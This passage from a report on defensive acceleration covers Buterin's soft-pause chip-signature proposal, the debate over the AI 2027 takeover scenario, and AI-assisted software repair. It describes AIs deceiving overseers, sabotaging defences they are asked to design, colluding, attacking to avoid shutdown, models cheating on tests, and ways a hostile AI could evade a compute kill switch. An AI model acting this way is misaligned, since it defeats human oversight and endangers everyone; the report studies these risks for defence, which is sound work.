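Such a rule would need limits, because an owner who has left a known flaw unrepaired for six months, as many victims of the Slammer worm had, is easier to blame than one whose supplier sent a faulty update. A clinic with assets of £1 million can also lose no more than that, however much damage its computers do, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Compulsory insurance would help, but one flaw in a popular product could make thousands of owners liable on the same day and bankrupt their insurers. Courts also could not award damages after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

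### A switch for the world's computing power

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause". Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks this could decide a fast-moving conflict between people and a runaway AI, and would give people time to strengthen their defences.

In the more advanced version, every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that lets it run only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could let one company or army keep running its chips while stopping the rest. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

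The plan would take years to become effective because it covers only new chips. If the world's AI computing power triples every year and every new chip has the switch, those chips will provide about 89% of the total after two years and 96% after three. Even shutting them all down could not cut computing power by 90% until after the second year. An AI could also do a great deal of harm in the week before its current signatures expired, and an existing dangerous model could keep running on the remaining computers, though in far fewer copies.

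Buterin had warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that "lots of people will try to gain control of" the machinery for pausing AI. His design reduces this danger without removing it. The three bodies could not use the switch to punish one country or favour one company, because it stops everyone or nobody. But they would still centrally control a decision with enormous consequences. Although the chips would belong to many owners in many places, they would all depend on the same instructions, like the constructors in the broadcast architecture.

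Requiring all three signatures also means that any one body can stop the world's AI computing. Suppose each has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly withholding its signature because of a political dispute, a mistake or a cyberattack. The chance of an unnecessary pause is then about 3%. If two signatures out of three were enough to continue, that chance would fall to about 0.03%, but a necessary pause would also be less likely. If each body had an independent 60% chance of recognising the danger, the world would pause 94% of the time under Buterin's rule and 65% under the looser one.

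A hostile AI could also exploit the stricter rule. It could deprive its opponents of computing power by disabling just one of the three bodies, but to keep its own computers running during a pause, it would need to forge all the missing signatures or defeat the component in the chips. Hospitals and security teams that relied on AI would lose it when they most needed it, unless they kept enough exempt machines for essential work.

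### Whether one strong defence can make up for a weak one

In the interview, the presenter, Rob Wiblin, put to Buterin a different objection to d/acc, raised by the computer scientist Wei Dai. AI will probably speed up many kinds of research, and a single discovery that strongly favours attackers could cause a catastrophe. Buterin replied that strong defence in some domains can compensate for weak defence in others. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole now favours the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago.

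On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader commenting on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* asked how strong cyber defence could make up for weak defence against disease. The reader also pointed out that nuclear weapons give offence a huge advantage in modern war. Deterrence has helped to prevent nuclear war, but it may not work against an AI.

Whether Buterin is right depends on how an AI attacks. Suppose a hostile AI could cause a catastrophe through a plague, a cyberattack or mass deception, with an independent 20% chance of success at each. The overall chance of catastrophe is 49%. Perfect cyber defence would reduce it only to 36%, because the AI could still use a plague or mass deception.

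Strong cyber defence helps much more if the AI has to hack a laboratory before it can make the plague. If the AI has a 20% chance of breaking in, and the disease then has a 50% chance of getting out of control, the overall risk is 10%. Cutting the chance of a break-in to 2% would reduce the overall risk to 1%. Buterin means this kind of case when he says that fixing cybersecurity would weaken every disaster scenario that involves hacking. But an AI that could pay or persuade someone with a laboratory would not need to break into one. Strong defence in one domain can therefore compensate for weak defence in another only if it blocks a step that the attacker cannot avoid.

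### Money and results by late 2026

Buterin's largest contribution to biological defence began in 2021, when the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu gave him a large share of their coins. He passed many of them to CryptoRelief, a group fighting Covid in India, and expected it to raise at most $25 million from them, but it raised about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half of the money on India's Covid response and medical infrastructure, and another part went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on airborne disease.

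By late 2023 Balvi had supported far-UVC research, air filters, cheap tests, masks, vaccines and EPIWATCH, a system that scans public data for signs of epidemics. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the basic measures against pandemics might need at most $5 billion of government money. Balvi's share of the Shiba Inu money was less than 5% of that amount. In January 2026 Buterin set aside a further 16,384 ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth about $45 million, for open and secure software, hardware and biotechnology.

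Investors have also taken some interest. In 2024, Entrepreneur First, which helps people found start-ups, opened a programme for defensive technology with the option of a $250,000 investment in each company. Buterin (2024) introduced the programme in *The d/acc Vision*, a ten-minute talk at Devcon, an Ethereum conference that gave a whole day to d/acc.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without d/acc. Starlink, Community Notes and several of Balvi's projects are older than the name. Buterin has noticed that when he praises a goal, the Ethereum community's response is often 10% changing their work and 90% redescribing what they already do in his terms. He also concedes that in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, companies keep the leading work proprietary.

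A product that anyone can copy and nobody controls is hard to sell. Buterin has promoted quadratic funding, in which a central fund adds to small donations according to how many people give. In the basic formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, their project gets $10,000, while a project with one $100 donation gets $100. But if that one donor splits the money among a hundred fake accounts, the project also gets $10,000. Buterin's later version limits how much any pair of accounts can bring in, which reduces this theft but doesn't prevent it.

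Donors also tend to support projects they have heard of and overlook the software those projects depend on. In deep funding, Buterin's newest response to this problem, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a given project. Anyone can submit an AI model to answer the thousands of questions the jurors have no time for, and the models that agree best with the jurors get the most weight. A hostile AI might use this process to influence which defences people build, so the jurors' checks would have to be frequent and hard to predict.

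### Shields that watch one another

Buterin prefers passive protection where possible. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* starts from a similar fear of central power but proposes an active defence, a "multipolar" version of the shields Drexler imagined. Sensors would watch for dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots. Their data would stay encrypted unless it met criteria everyone had agreed in advance, much as a sniffer dog reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else in a bag. If the sensors detected an attack, robots would stop it.

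The shield would consist of several independent parts, with no single organisation running them all. The parts would watch one another as well as the public, and if one abused its power, the others would combine to stop it. With five equally strong parts, four could overpower one. But three that conspired could defeat the other two, and so could an attacker who found a flaw in software that three of them shared. The parts would also find it hard to catch one another leaking private information, because a leak, unlike a robot attacking someone, may leave nothing for the others to see.

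Deploying the shield may be more dangerous than running it, because a country that feared its rival would finish first might attack pre-emptively. The Foresight Institute has "no simple answer to this problem", and it also has a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. It still favours trying, because it expects automated surveillance and enforcement to come anyway, possibly with no internal controls. That is a reason to prepare safeguards, but a weak reason to build the weapons early. Air filters and secure software carry no comparable risk of starting a war.

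### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

The e/acc movement objects that d/acc is too cautious. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the computing company Extropic and writes online as Beff Jezos. In April 2026, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published his debate with Buterin as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and whether open source and decentralisation would spread its benefits. According to the summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, e/acc wants the fastest possible progress, while d/acc wants more care to prevent both a concentration of power and a loss of control.

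Buterin restated his aim a month later in a conversation about "sanctuary technology". In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) use the term for systems that keep people safe and help them co-operate without taking away their freedom.

d/acc is pointless unless people can steer technology, because otherwise dangerous tools will arrive as soon as the protective ones do. Buterin's 2023 essay offers his best evidence that they can. Solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and public funding, and the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. The solar example supports the part of d/acc that speeds up good technology. The ozone agreement is closer to what a pause on AI would require, but it was easier to achieve because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals and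 they could sell substitutes instead, whereas AI developers have no safer product that promises to earn them as much.

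## Whether decentralised defences could hold against superintelligence: the dispute over AI 2027

Decentralised defence is hardest against a superintelligence that governments already trust. *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which such an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The project is a non-profit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary new powers while everyone else's defences do not improve. Kokotajlo accepted that good preparation could defeat any particular attack, so they mostly disagreed about who would build the defences and how soon.

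### How the takeover happens in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the race to build AI, with its rivals three to nine months behind. By the autumn of 2027 its best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. Safety researchers find warning signs, but the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. (In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.) Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using it internally in November 2027.

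Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. Politicians and military leaders come to rely on its advice, and the US armed forces give it a larger role after it warns them of new Chinese weapons. The Chinese AI uses similar warnings to argue for a larger role in Beijing. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace agreement under which both countries adopt a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' own goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

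By the time the disease is released, the outcome is almost decided. AI Futures Project suggests that December 2027, two and a half years before the attack, was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. A defence that stopped only the disease would leave Consensus-1 with its factories, its drones and the trust of both governments.

### Buterin's case for stronger defences

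Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects AI to progress more slowly than in the scenario but accepts its pace for the sake of argument. He notes that cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the scenario, yet its people in 2030 seem no better protected from disease than people today. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, he argues, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

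Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people could cut it to a third, and a stronger immune response in the airways could cut it to two-thirds. Together these would cut it to an eighteenth. He gives a range of ten to twenty times less transmission and concludes that even measles would stop spreading. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an eighteenfold reduction would be just about enough, but a tenfold one would not. His figures are also guesses, and the gain he expects from cleaner air is far larger than the one germicidal lamps produced in Australian care homes.

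Buterin doubts that a biological weapon could spread around the world unnoticed if enough places continuously sequenced the genetic material in their surroundings. Ordinary PCR tests would miss a new virus because they detect only known sequences. He admits that his measures do not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, but he thinks neither could deliver the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

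His defences need not stop every attack, because a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 60 and defeat at zero. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%. But an AI that expects people to shut it down soon might value its present position at only 5, and would then gain from attacking even with a 6% chance of success. Deterrence is therefore more likely to work on Consensus-1, which has a great deal to lose, than on an AI in immediate danger of being switched off. However, Consensus-1 could also use its position to weaken the defences before it attacked.

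### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin accepts that protection against disease will fail unless three conditions hold. First, local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable all their defences at once by hacking. Third, it must not control public debate so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition depends on choices governments will make over the next few years, such as whether they all rely on one security supplier.

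Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end. Attackers would have the advantage while only they had a superintelligent bug finder, but once developers had similar tools, they could find the bugs before releasing their software. Some flaws would remain because people's intentions are hard to specify and companies tolerate bugs in less important programs. Buterin thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He supports this by extrapolating a fall in bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, but the numbers come from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is weak support for such a large claim.

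He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed could not produce secure code for vital systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good point about what is possible, but the copies would have to work for the defenders, and in *AI 2027* they work for the attacker.

Buterin has since emphasised the dangerous period before defenders catch up more. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that in 2026 he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it left advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. He wrote that the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and to prove mathematically that new code is correct. He considers restricting what a model can do far less harmful than restricting who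 can use it.

Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less capable AI. Buterin accepts that giving everyone such a tool in time would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff, many of whom already consult several AIs.

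*AI 2027* does not depend on irresistible persuasion. AI Futures Project says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, Agent-5's users already want to believe it is safe, because the alternative is letting China catch up. An analyser could point out a misleading argument but could not remove that incentive.

### Attacks that nobody expects

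In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. Several other researchers joined the discussion.

Buterin had examined particular weapons and found each one unreliable. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, objected that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could think of. AI Futures Project had acknowledged a similar problem in the AI 2027 scenario, comparing its task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

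Passive protection partly answers Demski, because a filter or a secure program does not need to recognise the attacker. But each measure protects against only one kind of attack, and nobody can protect a society against every kind. Kokotajlo expected a real conflict to be messier than the clean strike in *AI 2027*, but still thought humanity's position would be grim once its governments trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

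Another commenter, Viliam, suggested that the AI could plan around the defences. It might design a virus and a filter that stopped every virus except that one, or keep a list of people with good filters and kill them in some other way. The first plan would be difficult with an ordinary air filter, which catches particles by size and movement, whatever they carry. It would be much easier with a vaccine, or with a detector that used a list of dangerous sequences. Killing the people with filters would require drones or soldiers, so the filters would at least force the AI to fight openly.

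### Who would build the defences

Demski's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the best AIs in the scenario would design the defences, and those AIs are allied with one another. They could fail to produce a defence that threatened their plan, or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo made the same point about Buterin's proposal for a wearable device that protects people from new infections. The technology might be possible, but the only systems able to develop it would have reason to sabotage it.

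Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that an AI might struggle to withhold good ideas for defences without exposing itself. OpenBrain could ask Agent-1, one of its early systems in the scenario, for the 50 most promising defences, and separately ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be evidence of misalignment. The company could then train the AI to stop holding back, and Davidson hoped it would also stop doing so on other tasks.

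Kokotajlo answered by comparing Agent-5 to OpenAI. Many people do not want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power, and outside experts could list reforms that would prevent it. He thought OpenAI was quite possibly pursuing none of the experts' best ideas, yet few people treated this as proof of bad intentions. Agent-5 could similarly run impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought the comparison was unfair because a company has far more power over its own AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true if all the company's staff distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees. Davidson doubted that a real company would make the effort and was unsure how much it would help.

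Comparing lists would reveal missing defences that the experts had already thought of, but not ones that only the AI could have invented, or flaws in those it supplied. People can check some products themselves, whoever designed them. For example, a technician can test an air purifier by releasing harmless particles in a room and measuring how quickly it removes them. Verifying that a complex vaccine has no hidden weakness is much harder, so a society that distrusts its best AI should prefer defences that it can test with simple instruments.

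An analyser for politicians is especially hard to check. Kokotajlo saw no company that could supply one, because no rival would have a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as Agent-5. He thought American leaders would rightly distrust a Chinese analyser. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, added that whether people could evaluate an AI's alignment in 2028 would matter more than whether they could build a trustworthy human-level AI by then.

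### Is six months too far behind?

Kokotajlo thought a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. In *AI 2027*, the copies of Agent-5 experience the equivalent of a century in six months, which would give them time to find an attack that the friendly AI had missed. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies had stayed within three months of the leader. But he expected that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

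Davidson replied that spreading physical infrastructure widely takes years, but so does an AI takeover, so a defender could start six months late and still succeed. He took this as a reason not to merge every AI project into one, because if the projects stayed separate, a single company with a trustworthy AI might be able to protect everyone.

Whether Davidson is right depends on the timing condition, that the defender's lag plus deployment time must be shorter than the attacker's preparation time. Suppose defenders get the necessary AI six months after the attacker and then need 24 months to equip buildings. They finish after 30 months, in time to stop an attacker who needs 36. If the attacker needs only 12 months, the defenders will have had six months to install equipment and will have done only a quarter of the work.

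On the timeline in *AI 2027*, counting from November 2027, the defenders would finish in May 2030, shortly before the attack. If they were nine months behind instead of six, they would finish in August, probably too late. But Consensus-1 chose when to attack because it was in no hurry and wanted to be nearly certain of success, and it would be unlikely to wait for the defences to be finished. Progress on them might therefore bring the attack forward. The defences would still help people if they forced the AI to attack with fewer robots and less political control, making it more likely to fail.

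Davidson's reply is strongest when the attacker also has to build things. Building a robot army takes time even for a superintelligence, but a cyberattack or a virus made in an existing laboratory needs little new equipment. Defenders could respond to such attacks in time only if they had done most of the work beforehand. In the example, they would need three-quarters of the equipment in place before the hostile AI arrived to be ready within 12 months.

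Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, doubted that people would prepare so early. He had not yet read Buterin's essay when he asked everyone who expected defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had prepared for chatbot-induced psychosis by building an AI to talk people out of it. He noted that even Covid had not led governments to end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. His examples show that early preparation is unusual, but they do not show that it is impossible. Germany adjusted more than 300,000 solar power systems before they could cause a blackout, though its engineers knew exactly what would go wrong and how to fix it.

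How much a six-month lag matters also depends on how progress accelerates. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs improve exponentially, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is always twice as capable. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a single breakthrough, such as nanotechnology, that lets its discoverer take over before anyone else can make the same discovery.

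### Several AIs, but perhaps the same flaw

With several leading developers, it would be more likely that at least one had a trustworthy AI. Suppose five companies each have a 30% chance of making one. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. If they all use the same methods and therefore succeed or fail together, it is only 30%. Demski worried that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs in similar ways on similar data. This is the same problem as software monoculture, and the British tests in which all five leading models cheated suggest that different companies' AIs do share some failures.

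If every superintelligence were misaligned, Finnveden expected them to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. GideonF suggested that one AI might instead do better by helping people defeat its rivals in return for, say, 80% of the universe's resources. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Any tools it gave them for checking its behaviour might be rigged.

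Davidson was more hopeful about such deals. He argued that only one AI would have to change sides to expose the others. People could offer it contracts backed by courts, while AIs planning to seize power illegally would have trouble trusting one another, much as revolutionaries often turn on their allies. Finnveden favoured offering deals but doubted that people would offer enough. He also thought that sufficiently advanced AIs could accuse one another with arguments too complicated for people to judge. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that humanity might not, but noted that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. The plan therefore seems most useful while people can still understand the evidence, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its data centre.

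Kokotajlo challenged Buterin and Davidson to write scenarios showing step by step how people would win. He predicted that Buterin would struggle when he had to specify who built the defences and when. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a scenario written with help from Kokotajlo's group, explores some of the same questions. In it, there are three leading American companies, two of them only a month behind the first, and one of the three makes a mostly aligned AI called Elara-3.

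In Veld's story, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with the misaligned Chinese AI, as Finnveden feared. It then publishes its own weights so that any government with enough computers can run it, and more than a dozen do. But Elara-3 has the support of the United States and far more computing power. The hostile AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain instead. Humanity survives but gives up three-quarters of the universe. At first, the deal also requires countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which is within the range Buterin proposed for his soft pause.

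A story cannot prove that competition would save anyone. Veld thought it was also plausible that the deal would collapse and world war would follow, and chose the peaceful outcome largely because it was easier to model. In the story, a trustworthy AI has the advantages of truth and human support, while a hostile one can break laws, act without permission and concentrate on whichever field favours attackers most. Air filters and other civilian defences play little part in the outcome, which depends mainly on computing power and the threat of war.

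### Armour, hunting and armies

Buterin would rather make potential victims harder to harm than hunt down every possible attacker, an approach he summarises as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting every attacker would require one dominant power to watch everyone, and a hostile AI could capture that power's surveillance system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it works, but gives murder as a case where it does not. Society cannot make everyone invulnerable, so it catches murderers instead. He puts superintelligence in the same category, and thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AIs are always aligned. Weaker hostile AIs might then be tolerable. The comparison is imperfect because police are usually much stronger than the people they pursue, whereas nobody could hunt down the world's strongest AI if it were hostile.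 Kokotajlo's strategy therefore depends on preventing such an AI from being built, or at least from gaining power.

He also argued that even if France had a power grid and computer networks that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. Finnveden pointed out that Buterin's first condition was meant to prevent any one AI from controlling such an army. He thought that local police forces could not stand up to a national army, but that a government might buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but expected it not to, because doing so would slow the country down in the race with China and its leaders would already trust OpenBrain's AI.

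Despite their dispute, Buterin and Kokotajlo both oppose relying on a single dominant AI, and Kokotajlo accepted Buterin's warning that hostility to open source could be dangerous. Buterin still supports alignment research, more openness from AI companies, and a slower approach to superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern AI development together, and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage. A commenter on the forum objected that the United States and China could veto any binding agreement in the UN Security Council.

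### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to four assumptions about the world in which the defences would operate.

| Assumption | *AI 2027* | What Buterin's defences need |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading developers | One in the US and one in China, whose AIs join forces | Several, with rivals close behind the leader |
| Alignment of the leading AIs | None is aligned | At least one aligned AI that can help the defenders |
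| Speed of progress | Nine months from superhuman coding to superintelligence | Slow enough for people to install new defences |
| Control of deployment | Governments and armies depend on the leading AIs | Local authorities choose and check their own systems |

These assumptions affect one another. Slower progress gives rivals more time to catch up and local authorities more time to prepare, but neither helps much if every AI capable of designing the defences is hostile. A trustworthy AI is also of little use if governments refuse to deploy what it recommends.

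By 2026 there seemed to be more competing developers than the scenario had predicted, which favoured Buterin's argument. Veld noted that several American companies were competing for the lead. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about four months on one index, though they suspected that the real gap was larger. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one, as *AI 2027* had predicted for mid-2026. However, the race may not stay close if progress accelerates.

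*AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about the speed of AI progress, although some of its early predictions were too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario had predicted a score of 85% on one coding test by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Their forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down.

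If events after the scenario's publication in April 2025 happened at 75% of the speed it describes, Agent-5 would arrive around September 2028, ten months later than in the scenario. At the rate in the earlier example, defenders could install about two-fifths of their equipment in those ten months. They would have to start before they had a superintelligence to help them, so the measures Buterin can fund today matter more to the argument than the wearable devices he imagines for 2030.

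Other experts still consider a takeover a serious danger. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

### A plan to delay superintelligence

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published its own plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, which brings the group closer to Buterin. Davidson's exchange with Kokotajlo has continued, and Kokotajlo was asked on a Lawfare podcast to respond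 to Davidson's feedback on the plan.

Under the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers would have to publish their training methods and the designs of their most advanced models. This would help with the timing condition, since rivals could catch up sooner and everyone would have years longer to install defences. But if every company copied the best published method, their AIs might also share its hidden flaws. The developers would then lack the independence that makes having many of them useful, unless some deliberately kept using different methods, even if that meant falling behind.

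## AI-assisted repair of software and the speed of attackers

Defenders have used strong AI more for repairing software than for any other purpose covered in this report, so software offers the best evidence on whether they can stay ahead of attackers. During 2026, AI models found flaws in widely used programs much faster than people repaired them. Defenders now have long lists of known flaws and limited time to repair them before attackers find the same ones.

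### The life of a flaw

A software flaw usually begins as a programmer's mistake, which may go unnoticed for years. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the developers do not know about it, because the developers have had no days to fix it. In the usual process described in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), a well-meaning researcher who finds a zero-day tells the developer privately. The developer confirms the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and releases it with a short public description. Every organisation that uses the program must then check whether the flaw affects its systems, test the fix on them and install it. By convention, researchers publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one appears sooner.

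AI can speed up both sides at every stage.

| Stage | Use by defenders | Use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching code for flaws, ideally before release | Searching the same code for flaws nobody has fixed |
| Repair | Drafting and testing fixes | Spotting unfinished fixes in public code |
| Release | Identifying which systems need the fix | Working out the flaw from the fix and writing an attack |
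| Installation | Finding forgotten machines | Scanning the internet for machines without the fix |

Releasing a fix helps attackers because they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Turning those changes into a working attack used to take skill and time. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using an AI model from 2024, their published descriptions and the record of changes to the code. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's security researchers described at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needed a human for this step.

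### When more effort helps the attacker

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders may depend on how much of it both sides use. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, model a contest over a system with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker spends *A* units of effort on searching and the defender spends *D*, and each unit finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is:

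*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose the system has 100 flaws and both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more to use. Past the halfway point, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half, because an attacker can go through any gap.

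Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. First, full protection at any one point stops attacks there. Second, a defender who spends enough can protect every point. Third, a defender who spends less leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and nothing if it fails at all of them. They think drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably does not.

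The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but real developers add them with almost every new feature. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. AI could make each line of code safer and still increase the total number of flaws if people use it to write much more code.

The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the example, if each side finds 50 flaws at random, the attacker can use 25, but if both find the same 50, the attacker can use none. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) provides some evidence of overlap. It reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where AI found a flaw and another researcher then found it independently. They now plan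 to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Overlap makes it more dangerous to leave a known flaw unfixed, because an attacker with similar tools will probably find it too. The model's least realistic assumption is that defenders fix everything they find. If they fix only a share *r* of what they find, and both sides independently find *x* of the *N* flaws, the attacker can use *x*(1 − *rx*/*N*) flaws. With *r* at 80%, the number of usable flaws in the example peaks at about 31, then falls to 20 once both sides have found everything. With *r* at 50% or less, the number rises until the end of the search, so there is no stage at which more effort helps defenders. If AI found all 100 flaws and people fixed only ten, the attacker would have 90.

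### Organisations that repair slowly

Many organisations do not install fixes promptly. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow well-known advice. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 took advantage of such a delay. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited about two months earlier, yet the attack affected hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The same year, the American credit agency Equifax fixed a serious flaw in most of its systems within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million people. Equifax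 relied on employees to know which software ran where, although its own auditors had recommended an automatic inventory years before.

Some organisations also have to wait for their suppliers to provide fixes. After researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, developers quickly fixed the affected encryption software. But many industrial control systems and network devices contained a copy of that software, and their makers had to rebuild and test their products before customers could update them. This took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never received a fix.

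Murphy and Stone argue that neglect has often gone unexploited because there were too few skilled attackers. For example, suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom, for an average return of $2,500. A criminal who has to spend $10,000 on skilled labour would lose money on average. If an AI can do the work for $168, the median cost of a run in the British test described earlier, the attack becomes profitable. AI may also remove some of the habits and reused tools that investigators use to identify attackers, which would make criminals less afraid of prosecution.

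AI can also help organisations that are slow to repair their software. An automatic inventory might have found Equifax's forgotten application, and customers benefit when their suppliers use AI to release safer products. But every company's network is different, so someone has to adapt these tools to each one, and a company that tries to hire security staff after a wave of attacks will compete with other victims for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe model what happens when both sides invest more, but Murphy and Stone's evidence suggests that many defenders will not invest until an attack has hurt them.

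In 2025 Murphy and Stone did not consider writing fixes a bottleneck for most systems, and cited Google's claim that developers had met the deadline for fixing about 97% of the zero-days its researchers reported. Results from 2026 suggest that writing fixes has become a bottleneck for open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. For its AI Cyber Challenge, organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair them. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced fixes for 11.

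The systems therefore fixed about 80% of the planted flaws they found, enough for Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern to hold. But the competition left out the slowest steps, in which maintainers find time to review the fixes and organisations such as hospitals install them.

### Project Glasswing

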